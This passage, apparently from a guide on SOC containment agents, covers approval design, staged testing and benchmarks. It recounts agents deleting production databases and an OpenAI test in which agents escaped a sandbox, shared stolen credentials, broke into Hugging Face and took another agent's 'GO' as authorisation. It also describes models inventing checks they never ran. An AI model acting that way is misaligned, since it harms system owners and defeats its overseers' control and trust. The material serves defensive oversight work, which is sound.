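Expert reviewers can judge only what they are shown, and the agent under review often writes the summary they read. In the finance workflow, the investigation agent reported a guess about malware as a finding. A reviewer who reads only that finding can check only whether the agent's conclusion follows from its own account. Darktrace found that 89% of respondents thought they had good visibility into the reasoning behind AI outputs, but a clear explanation can still omit a record that contradicts it.

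Ordinary code can build a better request from the original records. For Hansen's laptop it might look like this:

```
REQUEST 14:25   Isolate FIN-LT-27 for 60 minutes
User            L. Hansen, releases payroll at 17:00   [directory]
Sign-in 14:02   New network, commercial VPN            [sign-in log]
                Approved on her phone                  [sign-in log]
Contact 14:11   Domain not seen in last 30 days        [SIEM]
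Missing         Laptop records, 14:05 to 14:20         [EDR]
Agent's view    Account taken over, malware on laptop
Answer by       14:35, then the payroll manager
                [Approve]   [Refuse]   [Phone the user]
```

The agent's opinion comes after the records, so the reviewer can form her own view first. Each source links to the full record, and all three buttons take one click. The approval should cover only this laptop and this duration. It should expire if the workflow doesn't use it within a few minutes, since the evidence may have changed.

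The SOC also needs to know whether reviewers are reading the requests they approve. If they approve every request, the requests may all be sound, or the reviewers may have stopped checking. The SOC can help distinguish these cases by occasionally including a test request that has an obvious error and that the workflow would never carry out, even if approved.

### An approval budget for one shift

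Whether a SOC can review every containment request depends mostly on its size. The median organisation in the ViB survey received about 100 alerts a day, but the largest raised the average to nearly 1,000. Suppose an agent requests containment for 28% of alerts, the share it flagged in the earlier calculation. Suppose also that an analyst takes six minutes to read a request, open one original record and answer, and can spend a quarter of an eight-hour shift on these reviews.

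| | 100 alerts a day, one analyst on shift | 1,000 alerts a day, two analysts on shift |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts per shift | 33 | 333 |
| Requests per shift | 9 | 93 |
| Time needed | 54 minutes | 558 minutes |
| Time available | 120 minutes | 240 minutes |

The smaller SOC can review everything while somebody is on duty, but it struggles to staff the night shift. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 21 shifts a week, or 4.2 people working five shifts each, before allowing for holidays and illness. In the ViB survey, 18% of SOCs had fewer than five full-time analysts.

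The larger SOC needs more than twice the time it has. If its analysts try to answer every request anyway, they will have about two and a half minutes for each and will probably stop opening the records. Halving the agent's false alarms would still leave about 50 requests, or 300 minutes of work.

The SOC could instead take some requests out of the queue. Suppose 35 of the 93 concern ordinary staff laptops, and the agent may isolate those without asking. This stays within the cap of five isolations an hour, which allows at most 40 per shift. Another 30 requests come from five common causes, such as a software rollout, and the workflow merges them into five. That leaves

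93 − 35 − 25 = 33 requests, or 198 minutes.

The SOC can use the remaining 42 minutes to review seven of the 35 automatic isolations afterwards. If one in eight is wrong, a random sample of seven has about a 60% chance of including a mistake. That is too low to protect the individual employee, but over a few weeks the reviews would give the SOC a reasonable estimate of the error rate.

The budget is an average, but attacks come in bursts. If ten requests arrive together and both analysts work on nothing else, they answer the last one after 30 minutes, which is about the average breakout time. An attacker could also cause such a burst deliberately. The workflow should therefore rank requests by possible damage instead of arrival time, and alert the analysts' manager when the queue exceeds a set length.

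### An approval table for the finance workflow

The Five Eyes agencies recommend that agents stop and escalate to a person in uncertain situations. This is a sensible default, but in a SOC, stopping can leave a real attacker connected. The table therefore lists a separate fallback for each action, based on how easily the team can reverse the action and on its containment threshold.

| Action | Arrangement | If nobody answers |
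|---|---|---|
| Search records | Review of a sample afterwards | The search runs |
| Close an alert about somebody who can release payments | Approval by an analyst | The alert stays open and passes to the next shift |
| Isolate an ordinary staff laptop | Immediate action, with review afterwards | The isolation ends after an hour by day, or when the morning shift starts |
| Disable an ordinary staff account | Veto within ten minutes | The agent disables the account and the workflow phones the analyst on call |
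| Isolate Hansen's laptop on payroll day | Approval by an analyst | After ten minutes the workflow phones the payroll manager, and the laptop stays online |
| Disable Hansen's account | Approval by an analyst, who does it herself | The same calls, and the account stays active |
| Isolate the payment server | Approval by an analyst and the head of payments | A rule they agreed in advance blocks the suspicious address, and the server keeps running |
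| Wipe a machine or delete logs | Approval by two people | The request waits, however long it takes |

The response agent has no permission to disable Hansen's account, isolate a server or wipe a machine, so it can only prepare a request for those actions. It needs a separate, narrow credential to block the suspicious address. Without that credential, it could not carry out the fallback for the payment server.

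An unanswered approval request is most dangerous in the two rows about Hansen. If the attack is real and neither the analyst nor the payroll manager picks up the phone, the attacker keeps access to both the laptop and an account that can release the payroll. The SOC could make the laptop rule less risky by varying it with the time of day. An isolation that starts at 14:35 and lasts an hour ends at 15:35, well before the 17:00 deadline, so it could go ahead without an answer. From about 15:30 onwards, it would need a person's approval.

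The company could also authorise a second employee to release the payroll from another machine. Wrongly isolating Hansen's laptop would then do little more harm than wrongly isolating anyone else's, so the agent could do it without human approval.

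## Testing agents before widening their authority

The approval table for the finance workflow lets the response agent isolate ordinary staff laptops without approval. Before a SOC allows this, it needs to know how the agent behaves on the company's own alerts. It can't learn this from published scores, because they come from other systems and mostly from older models. Vectra AI also found no benchmark that compares the commercial products.

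### Five stages of testing

A SOC can give the agent more authority step by step, so that early mistakes do little or no harm.

| Stage | What the agent can change | Main measure | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past incidents | Nothing | Attacks caught, and harmless alerts that led to a containment request | It misses more attacks than the analysts did, or names a wrong target |
| Isolated range | Copies of company systems | Whether the attacker lost access, and what else stopped working | A command gets past the catalogue, or an undo fails |
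| Shadow mode | Nothing, though it reads live alerts | Disagreements with analysts | It would have closed a real attack or contained a protected asset |
| Approved actions | Live systems, after a person agrees | Share of requests that analysts refuse or correct | A command runs without a matching approval, or reviewers approve a deliberately faulty test request |
| One automatic action | Ordinary staff laptops | Wrong isolations, and time until release | Wrong isolations exceed a weekly limit, or one hits a protected machine |

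The SOC should write down the stopping rules before the test starts, because a team that has spent months on an agent can usually find a reason why a failure doesn't count. The weekly limit on mistakes can be based on what each one costs. If wrongly isolating a laptop costs $200 and the company will accept losses of $2,000 a week, the limit is ten wrong isolations a week. When a test is stopped, the team fixes the fault, adds the failed case to the replay set and goes back to replay.

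The company should also run its existing playbook on the agent's test cases. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organisations to consider simpler solutions for repetitive work, which may carry less risk than an agent. If the playbook isolates the right laptops as reliably as the agent, the company doesn't need an agent for that job.

### Replaying past incidents

In a replay, the agent receives an old alert, its tools return stored records, and its commands go to a log. The records must stop at the time of the alert. If the case file still contains the analyst's closing note, the agent can copy the verdict. If the agent requests data that nobody saved, the tool should report that the record is unavailable, because an empty result would suggest that nothing happened.

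The replay set needs attacks, harmless alerts, and some cases with planted text, including plausible false explanations. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, warns that developers can fit their prompts to a fixed test without improving the agent. The SOC should therefore keep some cases hidden from whoever builds the workflow.

Amazon Web Services built a large test of this kind, SIR-Bench. Begimher and colleagues took 129 incident patterns from the company's response records and re-enacted them in separate cloud environments, so that the logs came from real activity. They used a language model to vary details such as names, regions and timing, which produced 794 cases, and security engineers reviewed the variations. Amazon's own agent missed 14 of the 475 attacks (97.1% detected) and classified 85 of the 319 false alarms as attacks (73.4% correctly rejected).

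The test also measured whether the agent discovered facts that were not in the alert. An agent could otherwise score well by learning that a certain kind of alert is usually real, without investigating anything. Amazon's agent found 41.9% of the new facts the engineers expected.

Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The rejection rates for the four attack categories imply about 69% overall, and the rates for new facts imply about 34%. Amazon also created the agent, the cases and the grading, and its figures for human analysts come from everyday operations, not from the same cases.

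The agent did worst on alerts about malicious files, the result that matters most for the finance workflow. It rejected only 47.8% of false alarms of this type because the logs covered activity in the cloud account and did not show what ran on each machine. A replay for an agent that isolates laptops therefore has to include EDR records.

An agent that does well when given an alert may do badly without one. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tested five models on databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records. The models had to flag the exact time of each malicious event, with no hints. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, flagged 3.8% of the malicious events on average. To pass, a model had to flag at least half of the malicious events for every attacker tactic. Opus reached that level for 5 of 13 tactics, and the other four models reached it for none.

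Kumar is the founder and chief executive of Simbian, which sells AI agents for SOCs. He told SecurityBrief that models need a sophisticated harness, and his company benefits when models fail without one. He also said that Simbian reaches 95% accuracy in customers' systems, but that figure comes from a different task.

The 3.8% may also make the models look worse than they would be in practice. One attack can leave hundreds of records, and an analyst may need only a few of them to start an investigation. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* covers a later run with 11 models, in which a score for coverage of tactics was 0.46 while the share of events flagged was 4.49%. A SOC should decide before a replay whether to count log records, tactics or whole incidents.

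### Plans that stop too early

An agent that finds an attack may still be unable to end it. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on ten compromised cloud servers in July. Each model received a frozen copy of a server's disk and the alerts and scan results from a security product. Only 30–40% of the attacker's actions had raised alerts, so the model had to find the rest by searching the disk. It then wrote reports on the intrusion and a plan for repairing the server.

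Three AI models graded the reports against 280 checkpoints, giving up to three points for detecting each problem and two for planning its repair. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 79.0% for detection and 65.7% for planning, an average of 72.4%. No model found every problem and planned every repair on any of the ten servers.

Opus 4.7's average covers only nine servers, because the model refused every attempt at the tenth on safety grounds. If the tenth counted as zero, the average would fall to about 65% and the model would drop from first place to seventh. A SOC should count refusals as failures, since an agent that refuses to investigate leaves the attacker in place.

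All 23 models scored lower on planning than on detection. GPT-5.5 had the widest gap, scoring 70.7% on detection and 36.0% on planning. The models usually proposed a correct first step, such as deleting the malicious file, but often left out later steps, such as changing the leaked passwords or checking that the server's normal services still worked. They were also weak at finding things that would let an attacker back in after a restart, such as scheduled tasks. They averaged 58.8% on this, though a conventional scanner scored only 2.1%.

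The grading looks fairly reliable. One of the graders was Opus 4.7 itself, but Wang and colleagues found no sign that any grader noticeably favoured its own maker's models. A security expert who graded 60 of the checkpoints agreed closely with the AI scores.

However, the graders only scored written plans; nobody ran them. A plan with full marks could still fail because a command didn't work on the server, or it could break the website the server was hosting. To find that out, a SOC has to let the agent act on a copy of the server.

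### Attacking an isolated range

An isolated range is a small network with copies of the company's systems, where the agent's commands really run. It must have its own credentials and no route to live systems. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems, so the isolation needs testing too.

Prinos and Brush (2026) describe in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* how much work a realistic range takes. Their lab had eight machines protected by Microsoft Defender, and the attacker was NodeZero, an automated penetration tester sold by their employer, Horizon3.ai. In each round, an agent chose protective settings, NodeZero attacked for one to two hours, and the agent received the results before choosing again. A range for testing containment agents would face the same problems, although the agents in this study did not perform containment.

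The effects of one test can spoil the next. Alerts from earlier attacks raised the machines' risk scores, and Defender then disabled accounts and stopped the attacker so early that several tests in a row produced almost no data. Between runs, the researchers had to close old alerts, release isolated machines and reset the risk scores. Someone also had to release contained users by hand because that step had no programming interface.

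It can also be hard to tell which system stopped an attack. Across 16 tests, the rules the agents had chosen accounted for less than 2% of the blocks Defender recorded, and almost all the others came from Defender's own automated response. The true share may be higher, because Defender reports repeated blocks by these rules only once an hour for each process. One of the agents' rules, meant to stop password theft, fired 55 times, but mostly on ordinary Windows activity. A SOC that only counted blocked attacks would have credited the agent with Defender's work. It should run each attack once with the agent switched off, and record which identity sent each command.

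The product can change during the test. In two runs two days apart, with the same settings and no agent, Defender's automated response made 8.9 times as many blocks in one run as in the other. Leftover alerts may explain part of this difference, since the researchers introduced the full clean-up only later. Either way, a SOC that tested an old agent one day and a new one two days later could have mistaken the difference for an improvement.

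Prinos and Brush also compared Defender's records with the attacker's. NodeZero recorded 15 attempts as stopped by some defence, but Defender's telemetry had no matching block for two of them. The sample is tiny, but the mismatch is a good reason to keep a separate record of what the attacker did.

### Checks the agent never made

An agent can reach the right verdict but describe an investigation it never carried out. For example, it might report that a malware database lists a file as clean without querying it. Most tests would miss this. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) reports that many developers advertise security agents as tool users, but most assessments score only the final result.

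When Elastic tests models for its security platform, it plants a simulated intrusion in a working installation and gives each model the same 21 requests, from checking a file to handling a confirmed incident in several steps. The tools are live, so a model that decides to open a case opens a real one, and Elastic records every tool call with its inputs and results. The suspicious file is a harmless standard test file that antivirus programs deliberately label as malicious, so the correct verdict is always "malicious".

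In Elastic's tests, some models invented verdicts without running the check, and others made up a risk score they could have looked up. Some wrote automated workflows that read well but failed when run. In its account of the method, Elastic does not say how often each failure happened.

Elastic caps an answer's score at 6 out of 10 if it lacks the tool calls that the task required. That seems too lenient for an agent that can take containment actions. In the finance workflow, the whole case should fail if the agent claims to have checked Hansen's sign-in history but the tool log contains no such query. Ordinary code can enforce this by comparing each claimed check with the tool log before the case reaches the response agent.

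Elastic also counts crashes and timeouts separately from quality, so a model that crashes or times out a third of the time can still have a high quality score. A SOC needs both numbers because the attacker keeps working whether the agent gives a wrong answer or no answer.

### Decisions that unfold over hours

A containment agent also has to decide when to act, and single-turn question-and-answer tests don't measure this. SentinelOne's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* criticises a multiple-choice benchmark from Meta on these grounds, since analysts have to choose when to stop investigating and escalate.

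Cai, DeStefano and colleagues (2026), in *Design Principles for the Construction of a Benchmark Evaluating Security Operation Capabilities*, propose a test called SOC-bench that includes time. It follows the 2021 ransomware attack on the fuel company Colonial Pipeline through five linked tasks:

- detecting the attack early
- examining the damaged files
- working out what data the attacker stole
- identifying the attacker and its methods
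- recommending containment

New evidence arrives in 30-minute stages, and some of it is late, missing or wrong. The agent gets no hints about how the tasks depend on one another. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* also models such dependencies, but it guides the model through a standard workflow.

In each stage, an agent can earn 20 points for its containment action, 40 for the targets and 40 for the reasoning. It loses 20 points for each part that is wrong or missing. If the evidence does not yet justify containment, the correct answer is to do nothing and explain why, which can earn full marks. This addresses a weakness of tests in which every case contains an attack the agent should stop.

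The penalties are still crude. An agent loses the same 20 points for isolating the wrong server as for failing to isolate the right one, although the actual losses could differ enormously. The agent only recommends actions, so its mistakes do no damage. Models' training data may also include news reports of the Colonial Pipeline attack. SOC-bench is a design with no results so far, but a SOC could already borrow its practices of releasing evidence in stages and scoring a justified decision to wait.

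SOC-bench deliberately scores only the agent's answer, whereas Elastic also penalises an agent that answers without making the right tool calls. Elastic's approach is safer for a containment agent, because an agent that guesses correctly in a test will sooner or later guess wrongly on a live system.

### Why the scores cannot be ranked

Claude Opus 4.6 came first in the Cyber Defense Benchmark with 3.8% and second in SecRespond with about 68%. On the OpenSec leaderboard, it took at least one wrong containment action in nearly every episode. These results are compatible because the tests measure different things.

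| Test | Evidence | Task | Grader | What lowers the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIR-Bench | Alert and cloud logs | Verdict and new facts | Known answers and text matching | Missed attacks and false alarms, counted separately |
| Cyber Defense Benchmark | Raw Windows logs | Time of each malicious event | Labels based on detection rules | Missed events |
| SecRespond | Disk copy, alerts and scans | Reports and a repair plan | Three AI models | Missed problems and incomplete repairs |
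| Elastic | Live tools and a simulated intrusion | 21 requests | A judge who cannot see the model's name | Wrong answers and missing tool calls |
| SOC-bench | Logs released in stages | Five linked tasks | Points for each outcome | Wrong or missing actions |

Amazon's 97.1% is the share of attacks that its agent recognised, while Opus 4.7's 72.4% combines partial marks for detection and repair, so a SOC cannot conclude from these figures that Amazon's agent is better. Even within one test, the ranking of models can depend on the task. Elastic found that a model that excels at threat hunting may be mediocre at a multi-step response.

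OpenAI has since replaced the GPT-5 models in these tests with GPT-6.2 Astra, Google has released Gemini 4, and Anthropic has newer models than Opus 4.7. None of these newer models appears to have published SecRespond or Cyber Defense Benchmark scores. Elastic updates its results continuously, but the newest detailed results on defence are from Canale's November simulation, in which Gemini 4 still dismissed some real attacks.

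Test scores can become outdated quickly, as the UK AI Security Institute's tests of models' attack skills showed. Models' defensive skills may have improved as much, so the 3.8% is weak evidence about what current models can do.

### From shadow mode to the first automatic action

In shadow mode, the agent handles live alerts alongside the analysts, but the workflow only records its recommendations. Analysts should decide before they see what the agent recommended, or they may simply agree with it. A third person then settles the disagreements using the original records. They should also check a sample of the cases where the agent and analyst agreed, since both may have made the same mistake.

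Two of Amazon's engineers who independently judged the SIR-Bench cases gave the same verdict 94.2% of the time, so perfect agreement between agent and analyst is not a sensible target. Shadow mode cannot show what effect the agent's actions would have had. If the agent recommends isolating a laptop at 14:20 and the analyst isolates it at 14:50, nobody knows how the attacker would have reacted to the earlier isolation.

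Microsoft recommends a similar trial for Defender's protective settings. According to Prinos and Brush, it advises starting each setting in audit mode, which records what the setting would have blocked, and monitoring false alarms for 30 days before turning on blocking.

Once analysts start approving real commands, the share they refuse becomes the main measure of the agent. That share is useful only if analysts read the requests, and including some deliberately faulty requests helps check that they do. The SOC should also run each command's undo on a few live laptops, because a test range may lack the proxy that stops a laptop from reconnecting.

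Practitioners disagree about which actions to automate. In interviews for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), one thought automated actions were too risky, while another thought it was riskier to act late. The second said, "If an account is accidentally locked, it's not a big deal", because an administrator can unlock it the next day. This is probably right for most employees, but not for someone who has to run payroll that day.

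Isolating ordinary staff laptops for up to an hour is a better first choice, because the isolation ends automatically. The SOC could begin with one department during office hours and review every isolation. After a few weeks without a stop, it could review only a sample and extend the rule to other departments, and later to nights. Each new kind of action needs its own tests, because permission to isolate laptops is not evidence that the agent can safely disable accounts.

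Vectra AI reports that among teams in the ViB survey already running AI, 57% had a person review every verdict and 40% had senior analysts check a sample, but 5% had no formal validation.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose the agent handles 300 harmless alerts in shadow mode and never asks to isolate anything. Its true error rate could still be above zero. If it wrongly isolates a machine in a fraction e of harmless alerts, the chance of seeing no mistake in n independent alerts is

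(1 − e)ⁿ.

The highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%. For 300 alerts,

(1 − e)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so e = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%.

For larger samples, a good shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of alerts.

| Harmless alerts without a mistake | True error rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
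| 3,000 | 0.1% |

In a SOC with 20 attacks among 1,000 alerts, an agent that wrongly isolates machines on 1% of the 980 harmless alerts would make about ten wrong isolations. It would isolate at most 20 machines correctly, so a third of its isolations could be wrong even though it made no mistakes in the test. That might be acceptable for laptops at $200 each, but not for the payment server. A catalogue that makes the command impossible protects that server better than any number of clean test cases.

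Few agents will have a perfect record. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, the SOC needs to test about 473 alerts if the agent makes one mistake and 628 if it makes two. The SOC must choose the number of alerts before the test starts. An agent with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 alerts without a mistake. If the team makes a trivial change after every failure and starts again, that agent has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

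The calculation also assumes the cases are independent. If 300 alerts all come from one software rollout, they amount to little more than one case. SIR-Bench has the same limitation, because its 794 cases are variations on 129 patterns. If the agent got either all or none of each pattern's variations right, even a perfect score would show only that its error rate was below about 2.3%.

Testers need to count missed attacks separately. A SOC that gets 100 alerts a day, 2% of them real attacks, would need 150 days to see 300 attacks, so most of the attacks used in testing have to come from replay and the cyber range.

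Running each case several times helps find inconsistent behaviour, though it does not add independent cases. An agent that handles a certain alert correctly nine times out of ten will pass five runs in a row only 59% of the time.

### When to test again

Test results apply to the whole system tested, so changing any part of it, most obviously the model, is a reason to test again. In SecRespond, most newer models did better than their predecessors, but Kimi K2.6 scored 43.0% for planning, down from 50.7% for K2.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Sonnet 4.5 at detection but scored 34.4% on planning a thorough and verified response, compared with 66.7% for the older model. A company that upgraded for the better detection score could have ended up with less complete repairs.

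Changing the prompt can matter just as much. Wang and colleagues gave some models a written procedure based on how experts investigate and repair servers. GPT-5.4's planning score on one server rose from 26% to 83%, but GLM-5.1's detection score on another server fell by 12 points, probably because the model stopped looking once it had covered everything in the procedure.

A change to a connector can alter the agent's behaviour even if the model and prompt stay the same. If an update renames the field that holds the VPN provider, the triage agent may conclude that no VPN was used. A connected server may also start offering a new tool, such as one that isolates machines. Workflow changes are even riskier if they move a condition block or let a second alert type reach the response agent.

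The amount of retesting can depend on the change:

| Change | Repeat |
|---|---|
| Wording of a prompt | Replay |
| Model, or a connector that only reads | Replay, then shadow mode |
| Action, credential or connector that changes systems | Replay, the range, then approved actions |
| Order of blocks, or a new type of alert | Replay, the range, then shadow mode |

If the old version is still available, it can keep its authority until the new one passes. Otherwise the agent should go back to asking for approval. The builder should also name an exact model version in the workflow, so that a change to the platform's default cannot replace the model unnoticed.

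Running the old and new versions on the same cases makes small differences easier to see. Suppose they give equally good answers in 285 of 300 cases. In the other 15, the old version alone is right in 12 and the new version alone in 3. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 3.5% of the time, so the team should examine those 12 cases before upgrading.

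Some changes happen without the SOC making them. Defender's automated response behaved differently within two days under the same settings, and attackers change their methods. A short weekly replay, with a few recent incidents added each time, would detect some of these effects. The range tests take longer, so a SOC might repeat them every few months and after any major update to its EDR software.

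## Detecting, stopping and repairing harmful agent actions

An agent can pass every test and still do harm on live systems. It may go beyond its task to reach its goal, or make an ordinary mistake that spreads because other agents and programs rely on its output. Careful set-up reduces both kinds of failure but may not remove them.

### Agents that went beyond their task

In August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cites the case as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent achieves the stated objective in a way that conflicts with the user's intention.

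Agents with access to company systems have done more damage. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, johanstivenrengifo, a customer of the cloud provider Railway, describes asking Railway's built-in agent to analyse a connection error. The agent, which also had access to make changes, deleted the database and its disk, which held about 400 MB of production backups, and set up an empty replacement.

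In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Tom's Hardware, and the system at Railway, which hosted the database, then wiped the backups. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account by Abdelwahab, shows that the agent deleted the storage volume with a single request, sent with an access token. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway later restored the data, apparently in full, and extended its policy of holding deletions for 48 hours. Nine seconds is too little time for a person to press an emergency stop, so a delay built into the storage system is better protection against a command like this.

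Accounts differ on what caused another incident, a December 2025 outage of a cost-management service at Amazon Web Services. According to Reuters, the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions.

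The total number of such incidents is unknown. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, but Cyera sells products meant to prevent such damage. Some cases rest on press reports alone. For example, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) describes an agent that reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish television season.

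### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The most detailed account of agents exceeding their task concerns OpenAI's tests in July 2026. The company was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents break into software to retrieve a hidden answer, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. The agents improvised a message board inside a package manager, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198.

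The agents started looking for answers outside the test. They reached the internet on 8 July through a flaw in the package manager, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the others. By 13 July, agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

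Most of the agents had the right answer by then. They had read online that the grader also checked how an agent found the answer, so they kept going. OpenAI's own version of the grader did not check this, and the intrusion did not improve the agents' scores.

The agents also trusted one another too easily. One of them recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, and paused. Another then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. In the finance workflow, an agent's message must never count as approval, and only the approval block should be able to release a command.

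OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. One of its teams noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the package manager had crashed, responders took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. The responders had closed the routes they knew about, but those in charge did not yet understand that agents were cooperating.

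Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, partly because a language model was triaging its security telemetry. It disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data, and connected the breach to its own agents on 20 July.

### What carries over to a SOC

None of these agents worked in a SOC. OpenAI's agents were trying to break into software, and the main model's training had rewarded persistence. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often a containment agent would exceed its task.

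The finance workflow also blocks some of these routes. Its response agent has no shell and no permission to delete anything, so it could not repeat the PocketOS deletion. But SOC agents receive tasks they cannot complete. The EDR records for L. Hansen's laptop are missing from 14:05 to 14:20, and an agent told to reach a verdict might look for another way to get them. OpenAI now rewards models in training for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. A builder can do something similar by allowing "cannot determine" as a verdict and sending those cases to an analyst.

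Organizations also share the problem of keeping test ranges isolated. At Irregular, which tests models for OpenAI, a misconfiguration let models reach the public internet from an environment meant to be isolated.

None of the published accounts discussed here confirms an outage caused by a SOC agent, but this is weak evidence that such outages don't happen. Many SOCs still require approval for containment, so the log may record an agent's mistake as an analyst's decision. A mistaken isolation that ends within an hour looks like an ordinary IT fault to the employee. Companies also have a reason to keep quiet, because a public account would tell attackers how to provoke the agent. Even when an incident becomes public, its cause may remain disputed, as with Kiro.

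### A cascade in the finance workflow

A SOC agent can do widespread harm without exceeding its task. Suppose Hansen herself signed in through a commercial VPN, but the investigation agent reports that an attacker has taken over her account. Her account is protected, so the workflow asks an analyst what to do. However, last month the builder added a workflow block that copies any IP address in such a finding to the SIEM's watch list, so the VPN's address is now on that list.

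| Time | What the workflow does | What happens as a result | How the agents interpret it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:25 | Adds the VPN's address to the watch list | The SIEM raises alerts about four colleagues who used the same VPN that week | Four more accounts taken over |
| 14:40 | Disables the four accounts after nobody objects within ten minutes | The employees' laptops keep trying to sign in with stored passwords | Password guessing from inside the company |
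| 14:50 | Isolates the four laptops | A fifth colleague takes over their invoices and opens files he has never used | A fifth account taken over |
| 15:05 | Disables the fifth account | The job that prepares the payroll file fails, because it runs under that account | Sabotage of the payroll |

Every alert after the first reports a real event, but the workflow caused most of those events. The builder's cap of five isolations an hour allows all four, and nobody set a cap on disabling accounts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe a similar cascade, in which overloaded agents invent outputs and downstream agents accept them as true.

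How far a cascade spreads depends on r, the average number of further wrong containments that each one causes. If r is below 1, the expected total from one mistake is

1 + r + r² + … = 1 / (1 − r).

Suppose each wrong containment sets off three new alerts and the agent acts on 28% of them. Each mistake then causes r = 3 × 0.28 = 0.84 more on average, for a total of about six wrong containments, including the first. If the earlier findings make the agent more likely to treat alerts as malicious, so that it acts on 40% of them, r rises to 1.2 and the cascade keeps growing until a cap or a person stops it. After five further rounds, there would be about ten wrong containments in total.

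The workflow can reduce r by keeping a list of everything it has changed and sending any new alert about those accounts and laptops to an analyst for, say, the next day. It should not discard these alerts, because an attacker might be using one of the accounts. This rule would have prevented the four isolations at 14:50, but the workflow would still have disabled the first four accounts. To prevent that too, the builder could require a person to confirm a finding before it reaches the watch list.

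### Why other agents may not intervene

Each agent in this cascade does its own job, but none is responsible for noticing that half the finance department can't work. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this problem, which they call diffusion of responsibility, in *Aligning AI Teams*. They gave the same task either to one agent or to a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight coders.

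In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but meeting both requirements was impossible with the data provided. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases the finished program caught. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team scored 59 percentage points lower than the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 1 to 5 points for two less capable models.

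Teams of agents were less likely than single agents to test the whole program on real data, so they discovered the missed patients less often. They were also less likely to fix the problem when they found it. Averaged over the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. Only 4 points of that difference remained once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it.

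Several obvious remedies did not work reliably:

- having agents review one another's work, even with instructions to look for safety problems
- giving the team a group chat
- telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety

Making one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, helped more. The most reliable remedy was to do this and also have the project manager write a document setting out the safety requirements before dividing the work. The document alone did not lead to more testing, but it seems to have made the agents more cautious.

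The results varied by task. When the agents built a news recommender, Mythos Preview's gap was 3 points, and the other models' gaps were 12 to 17. Diffusion of responsibility also explained less of the difference on this task. Srinivasan and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, tested only Anthropic's models and no security tasks. A SOC would therefore have to test whether the remedy works on its own cases.

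In the finance workflow, a safety lead agent with authority to change everything would undo the separation of permissions. It would be safer to let the agent read every case but give it only one command, which pauses automatic containment. If planted text misled the agent, it could at most send decisions back to the analysts, though that could still slow the response to a real attack.

### Recognising the harm

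The first sign of a cascade may be a call to the help desk from an employee who can't sign in. The SOC should give the help desk a list of current containment actions and a direct line to the analyst on duty. Ordinary code can detect other signs, such as three accounts disabled within 15 minutes on the same evidence, or a business service that fails just after a containment action.

OpenAI now expects its responders to pause the activity behind any of its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In the finance workflow, the agent could disable five accounts and isolate four laptops in that time. An analyst should be able to pause the agent without asking a manager, then investigate.

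Pausing delays the response to real attacks until a person can act. The pause should therefore return the response agent to approval mode and leave the reading agents running, unless they caused the error. A second person should have to agree before automatic containment restarts. OpenAI is also setting clearer rules about who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it.

### Stopping the actions as well as the model

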